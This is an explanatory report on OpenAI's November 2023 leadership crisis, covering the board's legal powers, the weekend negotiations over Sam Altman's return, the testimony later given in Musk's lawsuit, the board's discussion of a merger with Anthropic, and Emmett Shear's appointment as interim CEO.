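# The weekend negotiations at OpenAI in November 2023 and Emmett Shear's appointment as interim CEO

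## Who could decide whether Altman came back?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Over the weekend, the directors discussed his return with him, his fellow executives and the company's backers, while also looking for a replacement. On Sunday night they named Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim CEO. Shear held the post for roughly 72 hours. By Wednesday 22 November, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

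At most companies shareholders can settle a fight like this by voting the directors out. OpenAI's investors had no such vote.

### What the directors could do on paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed far more money, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that went to the nonprofit, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on Columbia Law School's blog, explains that employees and outside investors who bought in signed a partnership agreement under which the nonprofit's board would govern the business and run it for charitable purposes. Microsoft, the largest backer, owned a minority of the operating company and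 had no seat on the board. OpenAI's charter stated, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Confino, 2023). A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, so the charter put humanity's interests ahead of investors'.

The nonprofit's bylaws, adopted in January 2016 and filed in California with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), make the sitting directors the corporation's only members. Only members can elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws, and a majority can do so in writing, without a meeting or advance notice. In November 2023 there were six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. Assuming the members had not amended these rules, four signatures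 were enough to remove the other two directors, so the three outsiders needed Sutskever's signature to remove Altman and Brockman.

Sutskever could not have had Altman removed much earlier, either. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, a record of pretrial questioning under oath on 1 October 2025, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one when several directors left in quick succession.

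The bylaws are stricter about firing a chief executive than about removing a director. A special board meeting requires 48 hours' notice to every director, and a written board decision requires every director's consent. Four directors could avoid both requirements by first acting as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board, then signing a unanimous decision as the remaining board.

Bringing Altman back also required a board majority, and with four directors left, electing a new director took three votes. Sutskever changed sides by Monday, but his vote alone could not restore Altman, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still made a majority without him. If all four had simply resigned, the corporation would have had no members left to elect successors, so the directors had to choose their replacements before they left. This is a large part of why the talks focused on who the new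 directors would be.

(OpenAI has since made the job of firing its chief executive harder. After a restructuring in October 2025 it takes two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by one of Elon Musk's expert witnesses that Shopifreaks, a trade newsletter, summarised in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).)

### The firing, and who could push back

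The directors told Altman at noon on Friday that he was fired. According to Brockman, they asked Altman to join a video call that did not include Brockman, and Sutskever told him there (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). The company announced that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which was hindering the board in its responsibilities. It declined to say what he had not been candid about. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim CEO. Brockman lost his board seat and was supposed to stay on as president, but he quit within hours.

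Toner testified in 2026 that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026). That weekend, though, the staff and the public had little more than the one phrase to explain the firing.

D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wanted a chief executive whom a board could oversee. They had leverage because Altman could not return without their votes, however many people demanded it.

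Altman and Brockman no longer had votes on the board, but they could threaten to build the same thing elsewhere with the same people. They wanted their jobs back, and Altman wanted the directors who had removed him to leave. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned on the first night, and by Monday nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow.

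The executives still inside OpenAI, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and Murati, pressed the board to take Altman back and step down. As Sutskever remembered it, they told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. They were running the company, so they were in a good position to know. The board had just given Murati Altman's job, and she was now working to reinstate him. She had also supplied most or all of the screenshots in the 52-page memo against Altman that Sutskever had written for the three outside directors.

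Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted the partnership to survive, preferably with Altman in it. The clearest account of its scale is a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted at length in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). The filing is an adversary's document, but it gives specific terms. According to it, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, which neither company announced, then committed $10 billion in 2023. In return, Microsoft received a share of profits and the right to use all the technology OpenAI developed during the agreement except artificial general intelligence (AGI), the better-than-human AI that OpenAI was founded to build. Microsoft also helped provide the computing power for OpenAI's systems.

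Microsoft could not outvote OpenAI's four directors, but it already had rights to the models and the computing hardware. That mattered more that weekend than a board seat would have. If Microsoft hired the staff, it would have most of what made OpenAI valuable, and the directors would control little more than the company's name and mission statement. On Friday Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to "Mira and their team". By Monday it had offered Altman and Brockman a new research group of their own.

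Venture investors had less leverage, but theirs affected every employee. When the board fired Altman, Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy shares from OpenAI's staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees could not otherwise easily sell their shares while the company was private. If Thrive withdrew or cut its price, they would lose the chance to sell at that valuation, and if the company collapsed, their shares might be worth nothing.

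While Microsoft was discussing hiring Altman and most of the staff, Lightcap worked out what it would cost to pay employees for their equity. According to Heath, he texted Altman and Nadella that it would be $25 billion, or $29 billion with the shares that Sutskever had already vested (earned the right to keep). The lower figure averages more than $30 million each for 770 people, although holdings were surely very uneven, and the tender offer would presumably have bought only part of them.

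Those numbers don't show why employees signed the letter. Someone who thought the board had treated Altman unfairly had reason to sign, and so did someone who was worried about a house purchase.

In June 2023, Altman cited the board's power over him as a reason to trust OpenAI, telling Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After his return, the philosopher Toby Ord said in Guest and Meaker's *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (2023), "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The board could and did fire him, but it had no way to keep the staff, money and computers at OpenAI afterwards.

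### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what the public learned during the weekend came from unnamed sources. Their accounts are useful because they were close to the talks and spoke within hours of the events, but they also wanted particular outcomes. Someone who told a reporter on Saturday night that Altman was about to return may have been describing the negotiation or trying to hurry it along, and a reader cannot tell which.

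A second body of evidence comes from a lawsuit by Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded. The firing was a side issue in the case, but it was useful to Musk because the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour long before Musk's lawyers did. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of exhibits, including text messages from the weekend and parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley. Most of those deposed later testified at the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, Murati by video.

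The trial did not settle who was telling the truth about November 2023. Before it began, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify". But on 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits, as Goldman noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

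So the testimony has to be judged on its own, and some of it is shaky. Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the firing. He could not recall which directors had left the board before it, or confirm the month in which he himself left OpenAI. He also told the jury that he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff, Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He could, however, correct others' accounts of what he had thought. A Wall Street Journal article had said that the staff's anger astounded him because he had expected them to cheer. Under oath he said that he had not expected cheering, only that they would not "feel strongly either way".

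Sutskever's testimony is also harder to weigh because he held billions of dollars in OpenAI shares when he gave it, and he thought that OpenAI was "probably" paying his lawyers. He testified that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and $7 billion by the trial. Lightcap's two estimates imply that his vested shares were already worth about $4 billion in November 2023. These figures are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between the tender offer and the trial. Sutskever may have sold shares, or Lightcap may have counted differently.

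That interest should bias his testimony in OpenAI's favor, which is a reason to take him seriously when he confirms that he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". His testimony is less useful for explaining why he changed sides. He said he did it because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and that on the Saturday he was not concerned about losing his equity. He may well be right about his own motives, but the same vote would have protected both the company and his shares.

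Other witnesses also had something at stake. Altman and Brockman were defendants, as was Nadella's company, Microsoft. Brockman testified that his holding was worth almost $30 billion, Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats and had their reputations to defend. Altman testified about "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" and misunderstandings, and denied that he had tried to deceive anyone, according to KTVU's courtroom log, *Live updates*.

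The lawyers also shaped the record by choosing what to ask. Musk's side focused on Altman's honesty. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether the process that led to the removals had been correct, whether Toner and McCauley came to board meetings in person, and whether Toner had links to people at Anthropic, a rival AI company. Sutskever volunteered that the process was rushed, and when the lawyer asked why, he said that the board was inexperienced. The text messages don't depend on memory, since people wrote them as events unfolded, but they also became public because one side or the other thought they would help it win.

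## What was negotiated over the weekend, and why did the talks fail?

Altman and the directors were probably talking again by early Saturday. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 a.m. Pacific time on 18 November, less than 20 hours after the firing, hoping to talk. Altman replied that he was busy with a board call. Nadella answered "Good" and asked him to call afterwards to discuss an idea. GeekWire found the exchange in the court filings. Altman didn't say which board he meant, but Nadella's answer makes most sense if it was OpenAI's.

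### Saturday: pressure on the directors

*OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) cites reports that Microsoft and three investment firms, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, were working to reinstate Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had also reportedly delivered only a fraction of the cash it had promised OpenAI. If so, it might have been able to pressure the company by withholding the rest.

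On Saturday, Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the firing had surprised the executives, that they had held "multiple conversations with the board" about its reasons, and that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023, *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*). The memo strengthened Altman's bargaining position because the board had accused him of a lack of candour without giving an example, and Lightcap had now told the whole company that wrongdoing was not the reason for the firing.

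McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were also calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). She was repeating what others had told the board, so this is better evidence of what the directors believed than of what Altman said.

At a meeting some time after the firing, the executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled under oath that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had said so "even more directly than that". The staff letter of 20 November attributed much the same remark to the board, so the account does not depend only on his memory.

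The remark must have sounded appalling to an employee with a mortgage and unsold shares. It is less strange coming from a director of a charity whose charter put humanity ahead of investors. On that view, the company is a means to an end and could in principle become so harmful that losing it would be better. Sutskever accepted this for "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but said that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. It is unclear from his paraphrase whether Toner was defending the general principle or saying that she would accept OpenAI's collapse that weekend. Either way, the remark weakened the executives' position, because their main threat was that the company would be destroyed.

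The press reported on Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and had then let a deadline pass. The directors had to elect their successors before leaving, so a director could sincerely agree to resign and still refuse to sign anything until they had agreed on the replacements. Letting the deadline pass therefore does not necessarily show bad faith, and it is also unclear whether the directors had ever accepted the deadline.

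Meanwhile, Microsoft was preparing an alternative for Altman. At 8:25 p.m. Nadella forwarded him a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying that the company had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft would "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk". People familiar with his thinking told Chang and colleagues that he was interested in returning to OpenAI, starting a new company, or both.

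### Sunday: what each side wanted

On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters and posted a photo of himself with a visitor's badge, writing "first and last time i ever wear one of these" (The Daily Wire). Brockman was also there by midday. At 1:24 p.m. Pacific, Chang and colleagues reported that the talks had reached an impasse over the board's makeup and role, but that a decision to restore Altman could still come quickly.

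Altman was open to returning if the existing directors left and OpenAI changed how it was governed. The directors had agreed in principle to step down but had not yet done so, and were vetting possible replacements. Several people told the reporters that Bret Taylor, the former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would be on the new board. A Microsoft executive was another possibility, but according to the same report, it was unclear whether the company would take a seat. Nadella has since said publicly that Microsoft did not want one.

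Taylor is the only proposed director named in the reporting from that Sunday. Much longer lists came out at the trial, including names such as former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene. Those lists come from a text thread dated Tuesday 21 November, which GeekWire published after the court removed the redactions, so they cannot show what the two sides were discussing on Sunday.

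VentureBeat reported that Altman also wanted the board to absolve him of wrongdoing. The directors would have found this hard to grant, because they had publicly questioned his candour and Sutskever's memo began by accusing him of lying. Clearing him without an investigation would have meant signing a statement they presumably thought was false, then leaving the board with that statement as their final account of why they had acted.

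The argument over the board's makeup had begun months earlier. In her deposition, quoted by Heath, Toner described discussions earlier in 2023 about adding directors. OpenAI considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Altman generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background", and Toner said he had contributed significantly to the resulting deadlock. In April 2023 Altman had also emailed the board to say that D'Angelo should leave because his company, Quora, sold a product that used several companies' language models, which Altman said was too large a conflict of interest. The directors had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable if a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which Quora was not doing. Toner thought the alleged conflict was an excuse, and that Altman and Brockman wanted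 D'Angelo gone because he had started to supervise the company more actively.

This history explains why McCauley could see Taylor as partisan even if the investors saw him as neutral. She testified that Altman had previously proposed him for the board, and that she had "concerns about his ability" to make disinterested decisions about Altman. She recalled that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor months before the firing, and that Taylor may have raised the problem himself, saying that he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him.

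McCauley's worry was reasonable, even though she was clearly struggling to remember and a candidate who volunteers his conflicts is behaving as a good director should. The next board would decide whether anyone investigated Altman and what happened to him afterwards. If he could choose or veto its members, the directors would have fired him for resisting oversight and then let him select his overseers. But Altman worried that a board chosen entirely by the people who had just fired him might fire him again.

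Nadella was not a neutral mediator, though he was expected to act as the go-between and Chang and colleagues describe him as "leading the charge on talks between the different factions". He had a subsidiary ready for one of the parties and little sympathy for the board's case. Early that Sunday, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, explained the firing in an email to Nadella and other colleagues. "I think the reality was", he wrote, that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026)). This made the dispute sound like trouble between an employee and his manager, and left out the board's duty to supervise its chief executive.

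At the trial, Nadella said he could not get clear answers from the directors about their decision, and suggested there may have been some "jealousies". "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He also thought a director should have called him before the firing. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella later suggested for the board had a background in safety, he answered that he did not think safety was the problem, GeekWire reported. He wanted directors with enough "maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

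The directors could have made it easier for him to broker a compromise by saying what they objected to in Altman's conduct. They may have kept quiet to protect Murati, since much of their evidence had come from her and a detailed explanation could have exposed her.

### Murati's rehiring plan and the Sunday texts

Murati was by then working to bring Altman and Brockman back, while the board was looking for a chief executive to replace her. As interim CEO she could plausibly hire employees, but she could not make Altman CEO or return him to the board. She seems to have rehired him anyway. Altman asked her by text whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes.

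The closest record of how the talks collapsed is the 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, which Field (2026) recounted in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it didn't work and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b". So Altman's side turned down an offer, or at least the beginnings of one, before the board ended the talks. Field does not say what the configuration was.

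Later Altman asked Murati for news from a meeting with the board. Could she "indicate directionally good or bad"? Nadella and others were anxious.

"Directionally very bad," she replied. "Sam this is very bad."

Altman asked to join the meeting, and Murati told him the directors didn't want him there. He asked what would make things better and said he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". Murati answered that the directors were convinced he had to go and had explained their reasons to her. Altman was also worried that the board might be preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him, which may be part of why he wanted the directors to absolve him.

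Altman then asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Murati replied, without explaining this, that the board wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that it would not be her. When he asked who it would be, she wrote, "New guy is rando twitch guy", meaning Shear. She added that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

Altman also asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati thought it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". Murati was summarizing the board's position to an ally at a very tense moment and may have exaggerated it, but her account is close to what Sutskever remembered Toner telling the executives.

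Field puts this exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning, without giving a time zone. It can't be Pacific time, because Robison's article named Shear at 8:55 p.m. Pacific on Sunday, and Altman would hardly have needed to ask who the new chief executive was more than five hours later. It can't be Eastern time either, because 2:30 a.m. Eastern is 11:30 p.m. Pacific, which is still well after the article appeared. If the exhibit uses UTC, which is eight hours ahead of Pacific time in November, Murati wrote "very bad" at about 6:30 p.m. Pacific on Sunday, roughly two and a half hours before the news of Shear got out. The full thread would then run from Sunday morning until around midnight.

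UTC fits best, but this is an inference, and another exhibit seems to conflict with it. That exhibit lists Toner's Slack message announcing Shear to the staff at 1:42 a.m. UTC on Monday, which is 5:42 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday, before Murati told Altman that the board wanted to install someone that night. At least one of the times is probably mislabelled.

### The board's statement and Murati's position

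Sutskever told staff on Sunday night that Shear would take over and Altman would not return. In a statement to employees, the directors defended the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, and that moving on from him was "necessary to preserve the board's ability to execute its responsibilities" (PR Daily's *The Daily Scoop*, citing the New York Times). They still gave no examples, so employees who had found Friday's announcement too vague had little reason to change their minds.

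Murati refused to endorse what seems to have been this statement. She was "not putting [her] name on this", she texted Nadella.

Toner sharply criticized Murati at the trial. She testified that Murati had told the directors she didn't want to serve as interim CEO unless they could "legitimize" their decision, and that Murati did not seem to understand that she had a pivotal part in legitimizing it herself. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also called her "remarkably passive" and said she showed no interest in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the firing.

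Calling Murati "passive" is partly fair. If she had told staff on Friday, as interim CEO, that she shared the board's concerns, the revolt might have been much smaller. But the word describes her poorly on Sunday, when she had chosen a side and was trying to rehire Altman and asking Microsoft for help.

Her explanation was that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had neither followed a trustworthy process nor been transparent about the firing (Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She also stood by her criticisms of Altman, calling them "completely management related". These positions are compatible, since someone can think both that her boss manages badly and that firing him without warning will wreck the company. It is harder to defend letting the staff believe that the board had no basis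 for its decision, when she had supplied so much of its evidence.

### Was the board negotiating in earnest?

Altman asked why the directors had said all weekend that they wanted him back, which suggests that he felt strung along. If he was right, the directors kept him talking to prevent a mass resignation while they found someone else. They did approach at least two technology executives about the job during the talks, and they had Shear ready on Sunday evening. Their statement also described removing Altman as the only way to defend the mission, which is hard to reconcile with seriously considering his return during two days of talks.

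But a search for another chief executive is weak evidence of bad faith. The directors didn't know whether the talks would succeed, and Murati was openly working against them, so they needed a fallback. Altman also had a fallback, the Microsoft subsidiary, and nobody takes that as proof that he never wanted to come back.

The better evidence suggests that the negotiation was real. The directors were vetting people to replace themselves, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were bluffing. Altman texted an ally privately that D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to agree on a new board. People close to the talks also seem to have believed more than once that a deal was near. Scott replied "For real this time?" when Murati texted him early on Monday that they were "close to having the board resign".

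The four directors also need to be considered separately, because any deal needed three of their votes. D'Angelo may have wanted a deal that Toner and McCauley found too favourable to Altman, and each of them could have told Altman something different about his chances. In that case, Altman could have heard truthful reports that the board wanted him back and, later, that it didn't.

The talks most likely failed because the two sides could not agree on who would supervise Altman after his return. Altman and Nadella rejected the arrangement D'Angelo was working on, and the directors would not give up control of the board on Altman's terms. The deal reached two days later supports this explanation because Altman accepted a board that included D'Angelo, stayed off it himself, and agreed to an investigation. Taylor was also on that board, so McCauley's doubts about him were not enough on their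 own to prevent an agreement.

D'Angelo could probably say the most about how close they came on Sunday, but Heath does not list him among the main figures whose depositions the court unsealed.

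## Whom did the board ask to replace Altman, and did it try to merge with Anthropic?

While the directors were negotiating with Altman, they approached at least four people about his job: Dario Amodei, Nat Friedman, Alexandr Wang and Emmett Shear. Only Shear accepted. The approach to Amodei later caused the most argument, because he ran Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, and the two sides also discussed merging the companies.

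### Anthropic and the first reports

Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with other former colleagues. According to KTVU, seven of the founders came from OpenAI's leadership. The founders had disagreed with OpenAI over how to develop and govern AI safely. By November 2023 Anthropic sold a chatbot, Claude, that competed with ChatGPT, but it was still a much smaller business than OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* mentions that Anthropic had reportedly sought a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, at most about a third of OpenAI's.

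On Monday 20 November, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a possible merger with Anthropic as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Its source was one person with direct knowledge. Amodei had quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic, and it was unclear whether the merger idea had led to any serious discussion.

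On this account, the board mainly wanted Amodei, and the merger was a way to get him. That makes sense, since he could hardly have run OpenAI and its rival at the same time without combining them.

Reuters followed with a slightly different version. *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, by Dastin and Dugar, cites two people briefed on the matter who said that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger. OpenAI declined to comment, and D'Angelo did not immediately respond. Someone who has been "briefed" heard the story from somebody else, possibly from The Information's source, so the two reports may not be independent.

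### What Sutskever said under oath

Sutskever's deposition contains the fullest account by a participant. He gave it in answer to questions from OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, who first asked about Toner's connections. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and so had Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever believed Karnofsky had also been associated with Anthropic at some point.

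Eddy then asked about a paper Toner had co-published in October 2023, which portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever had thought it strange for an OpenAI director to publish the paper, and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving.

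Only after this did Eddy ask whether any director had received "outreach" from Anthropic in November 2023. Sutskever had heard speculation but nothing definitive. Then she asked whether he knew of a merger proposal, and he did. He described two calls:

- On a call among the directors, Toner told the others about the proposal, under which Anthropic would merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership.
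- On a later call, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person. They expressed "excitement" and also raised practical challenges.

He first said this happened on Saturday 18 November, then said it was either Saturday or Sunday and definitely not Monday. He believed the idea went no further because of obstacles Anthropic had raised, but didn't know what they were. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

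He also said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, although he then said that "they reached out" with the proposal, which sounds like Anthropic. Both possibilities assume that Toner was Anthropic's contact on the board, which he may have inferred only because she was the one who told the board about the proposal.

He also became less certain about the other directors' views under questioning. He said they were "a lot more supportive" than he was. When Eddy asked whether all of them were supportive, he answered that "at the very least, none were unsupportive". He could not say definitely whether anyone had advocated the merger, though he recalled that Toner was the most supportive.

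Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. Asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." His memo against Altman suggests a fuller explanation. One passage, headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", dealt with an old dispute in which Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In it, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He testified that he didn't know them precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have refused outright. A merger under Anthropic's leadership would have given Amodei even more than he had asked for then, and Sutskever would presumably have had to work under him.

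He also disliked takeovers in general. Asked at the trial about an earlier proposal that Musk's car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI, he said that being absorbed "means to give up that dream", according to Lopatto's courtroom notes (2026).

Eddy's questions about Toner established that she and Anthropic's leaders had mutual acquaintances. Sutskever also had connections at Anthropic, having worked with both Amodeis at OpenAI. These links can't show who started the contact, because Toner's acquaintances would have made it as easy for Anthropic to call her as for her to call Anthropic.

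OpenAI had an obvious reason to ask about them, though, because firing Altman would look much worse if a director with ties to a competitor had tried to hand the company to that competitor the next day. Sutskever's answers may still be accurate, but this line of questioning helps explain why his testimony contains so much about Toner's part and almost nothing about what D'Angelo or McCauley did.

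### Toner's reply and the trial

Toner publicly disputed this part of the deposition soon after its release. "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," she wrote in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She also disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger, which Sutskever had said he opposed. She did not deny that the call took place or say who had arranged it.

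The same article wrongly says that Sutskever identified Toner as having suggested the merger. He said that she had told the board about it, that she seemed the most supportive, and that he did not know who had contacted whom.

In May 2026 the jury watched a video of Toner's deposition. She testified that the board had discussed merging with Anthropic and also making Amodei CEO of OpenAI, according to Field and Lopatto's (2026) courtroom notes for The Verge. "I thought it was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options," she said. In the notes, this quote directly follows the point about Amodei becoming CEO, so she was probably referring to that rather than to the merger by itself.

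Her testimony is compatible with her denial, because a director can agree to hear a proposal, and even think it worth considering, without supporting it. Sutskever hated the idea and may have taken his colleagues' willingness to listen as support. His fallback description, that none of them were "unsupportive", fits directors who were listening but undecided.

Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos* adds that the discussion took place on a late-night call, and that Toner thought a merger worth considering because the executive team was threatening to resign. It also says that Murati had become unwilling to serve as interim CEO, which pushed the board towards more extreme options. The article is an AI-generated summary of an AOL story, so details such as the hour of the call deserve little weight. But the explanation is plausible, because if the directors believed that OpenAI's managers were about to leave,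 Anthropic would have been an obvious place to look for replacements, as it was run by people who had once helped to manage OpenAI.

Sutskever repeated the core of his account at the trial on 11 May. Reuters reported that he confirmed the remaining directors had met Anthropic about a proposal for it to merge with OpenAI and take over the leadership, and that he said he was "not excited" about merging with another company. This is milder than "very unhappy" but expresses the same position. His trial testimony does little to corroborate his deposition because both come from the same witness. Toner's testimony corroborates it more strongly because she disputes much of what he said but agrees that the board discussed a merger.

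The other people who could settle the remaining points have said little in public. Anthropic does not come up in Field and Lopatto's notes on McCauley's video testimony, which cover Altman's honesty and OpenAI's profit incentives, or in the extracts from her deposition that Heath published. D'Angelo, Amodei and Anthropic do not appear to have given public accounts. Amodei's answer is known only from the unnamed sources of 2023 and from Sutskever.

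| | Press reports, November 2023 | Sutskever | Toner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the contact? | The board approached Amodei | Did not know | Says she did not arrange the call |
| On what day? | Between Friday's firing and Monday | Saturday or Sunday, probably Saturday | No day reported |
| How serious was the merger? | Unclear, according to The Information | One call with Anthropic's leaders; over "extremely briefly" | The board discussed it |
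| Did the directors support it? | Not reported | He opposed it; the others were "a lot more supportive" | Disputes that the others supported it |
| Why did it end? | Amodei declined, according to Dastin and Dugar | Practical obstacles that Anthropic raised | No reason reported |

### Was there nearly a merger?

OpenAI probably did not come close to merging with Anthropic. Both sides took the idea seriously enough to discuss it on a call, and Anthropic's leaders were apparently keen at first, but nobody has described a price, a draft agreement or a second meeting. The talks ended almost immediately, which is hard to reconcile with Marketing AI Institute's claim that the deposition shows "just how close" OpenAI came to merging with its top rival.

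The different explanations for why the merger idea ended are compatible if Amodei said he liked it but couldn't see how to make it work. One person could then fairly report that he had declined, and another that Anthropic had raised obstacles. Either way, Anthropic's side ended it. Sutskever's objection alone would not have been enough to stop it.

We can only guess what the obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute suggests, reasonably, that they involved the two companies' agreements with investors. Google and Amazon had stakes of up to $6 billion in Anthropic, according to The Decoder, and Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology. A merged company would have had all three competitors as backers, and it would have been difficult to settle their rights over a weekend, with OpenAI's staff in revolt.

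Anthropic also stood to gain from OpenAI's troubles without a merger. The two companies were competing for researchers and customers, and more than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic that weekend. If OpenAI collapsed, Anthropic could recruit some of its staff and customers without taking on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. There is no evidence that Amodei reasoned this way, but it would have been a good reason to be cautious about a merger.

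The Information and Reuters both reported that the board approached Amodei about becoming CEO and that he said no. Toner confirmed that the directors discussed him for the post. Sutskever described a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership but did not mention a separate offer to Amodei, at least in the published part of his deposition. So the board probably wanted Amodei as CEO, but it is less clear that it ever wanted the merger for its own sake.

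According to the 2023 reports, the board made the first call. That could be right, but if the sources were close to Anthropic, they had a reason to present it as the company being pursued. If the board did make the first call and Toner's denial is true, the caller was presumably D'Angelo, McCauley or someone acting for the board. (Sutskever is unlikely, given how he felt about the idea.) No public evidence points to any one of them.

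### Friedman, Wang and Shear

A day after its first report, The Information reported that the board was known to have approached four executives about the CEO post. Besides Amodei and Shear, they were Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems. The Decoder says the board turned to Friedman and Wang after Amodei refused. Both reportedly also refused, although The Information wrote only that the board had approached them.

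If that order is right, it supports Sutskever's first answer about the date. The board called Shear on Sunday, so it would have needed to hear from Amodei and approach two other people before then, which would have been easier if the contact with Anthropic was on Saturday.

Shear was well known in Silicon Valley, despite Murati's dismissive text about him, and Altman had almost certainly known him for 18 years. In 2005 they were both in the first class of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies. Altman joined with a location-sharing company called Loopt and later ran Y Combinator. Shear joined with Justin Kan and an online calendar, which they sold on eBay for about $250,000 after Google released its own.

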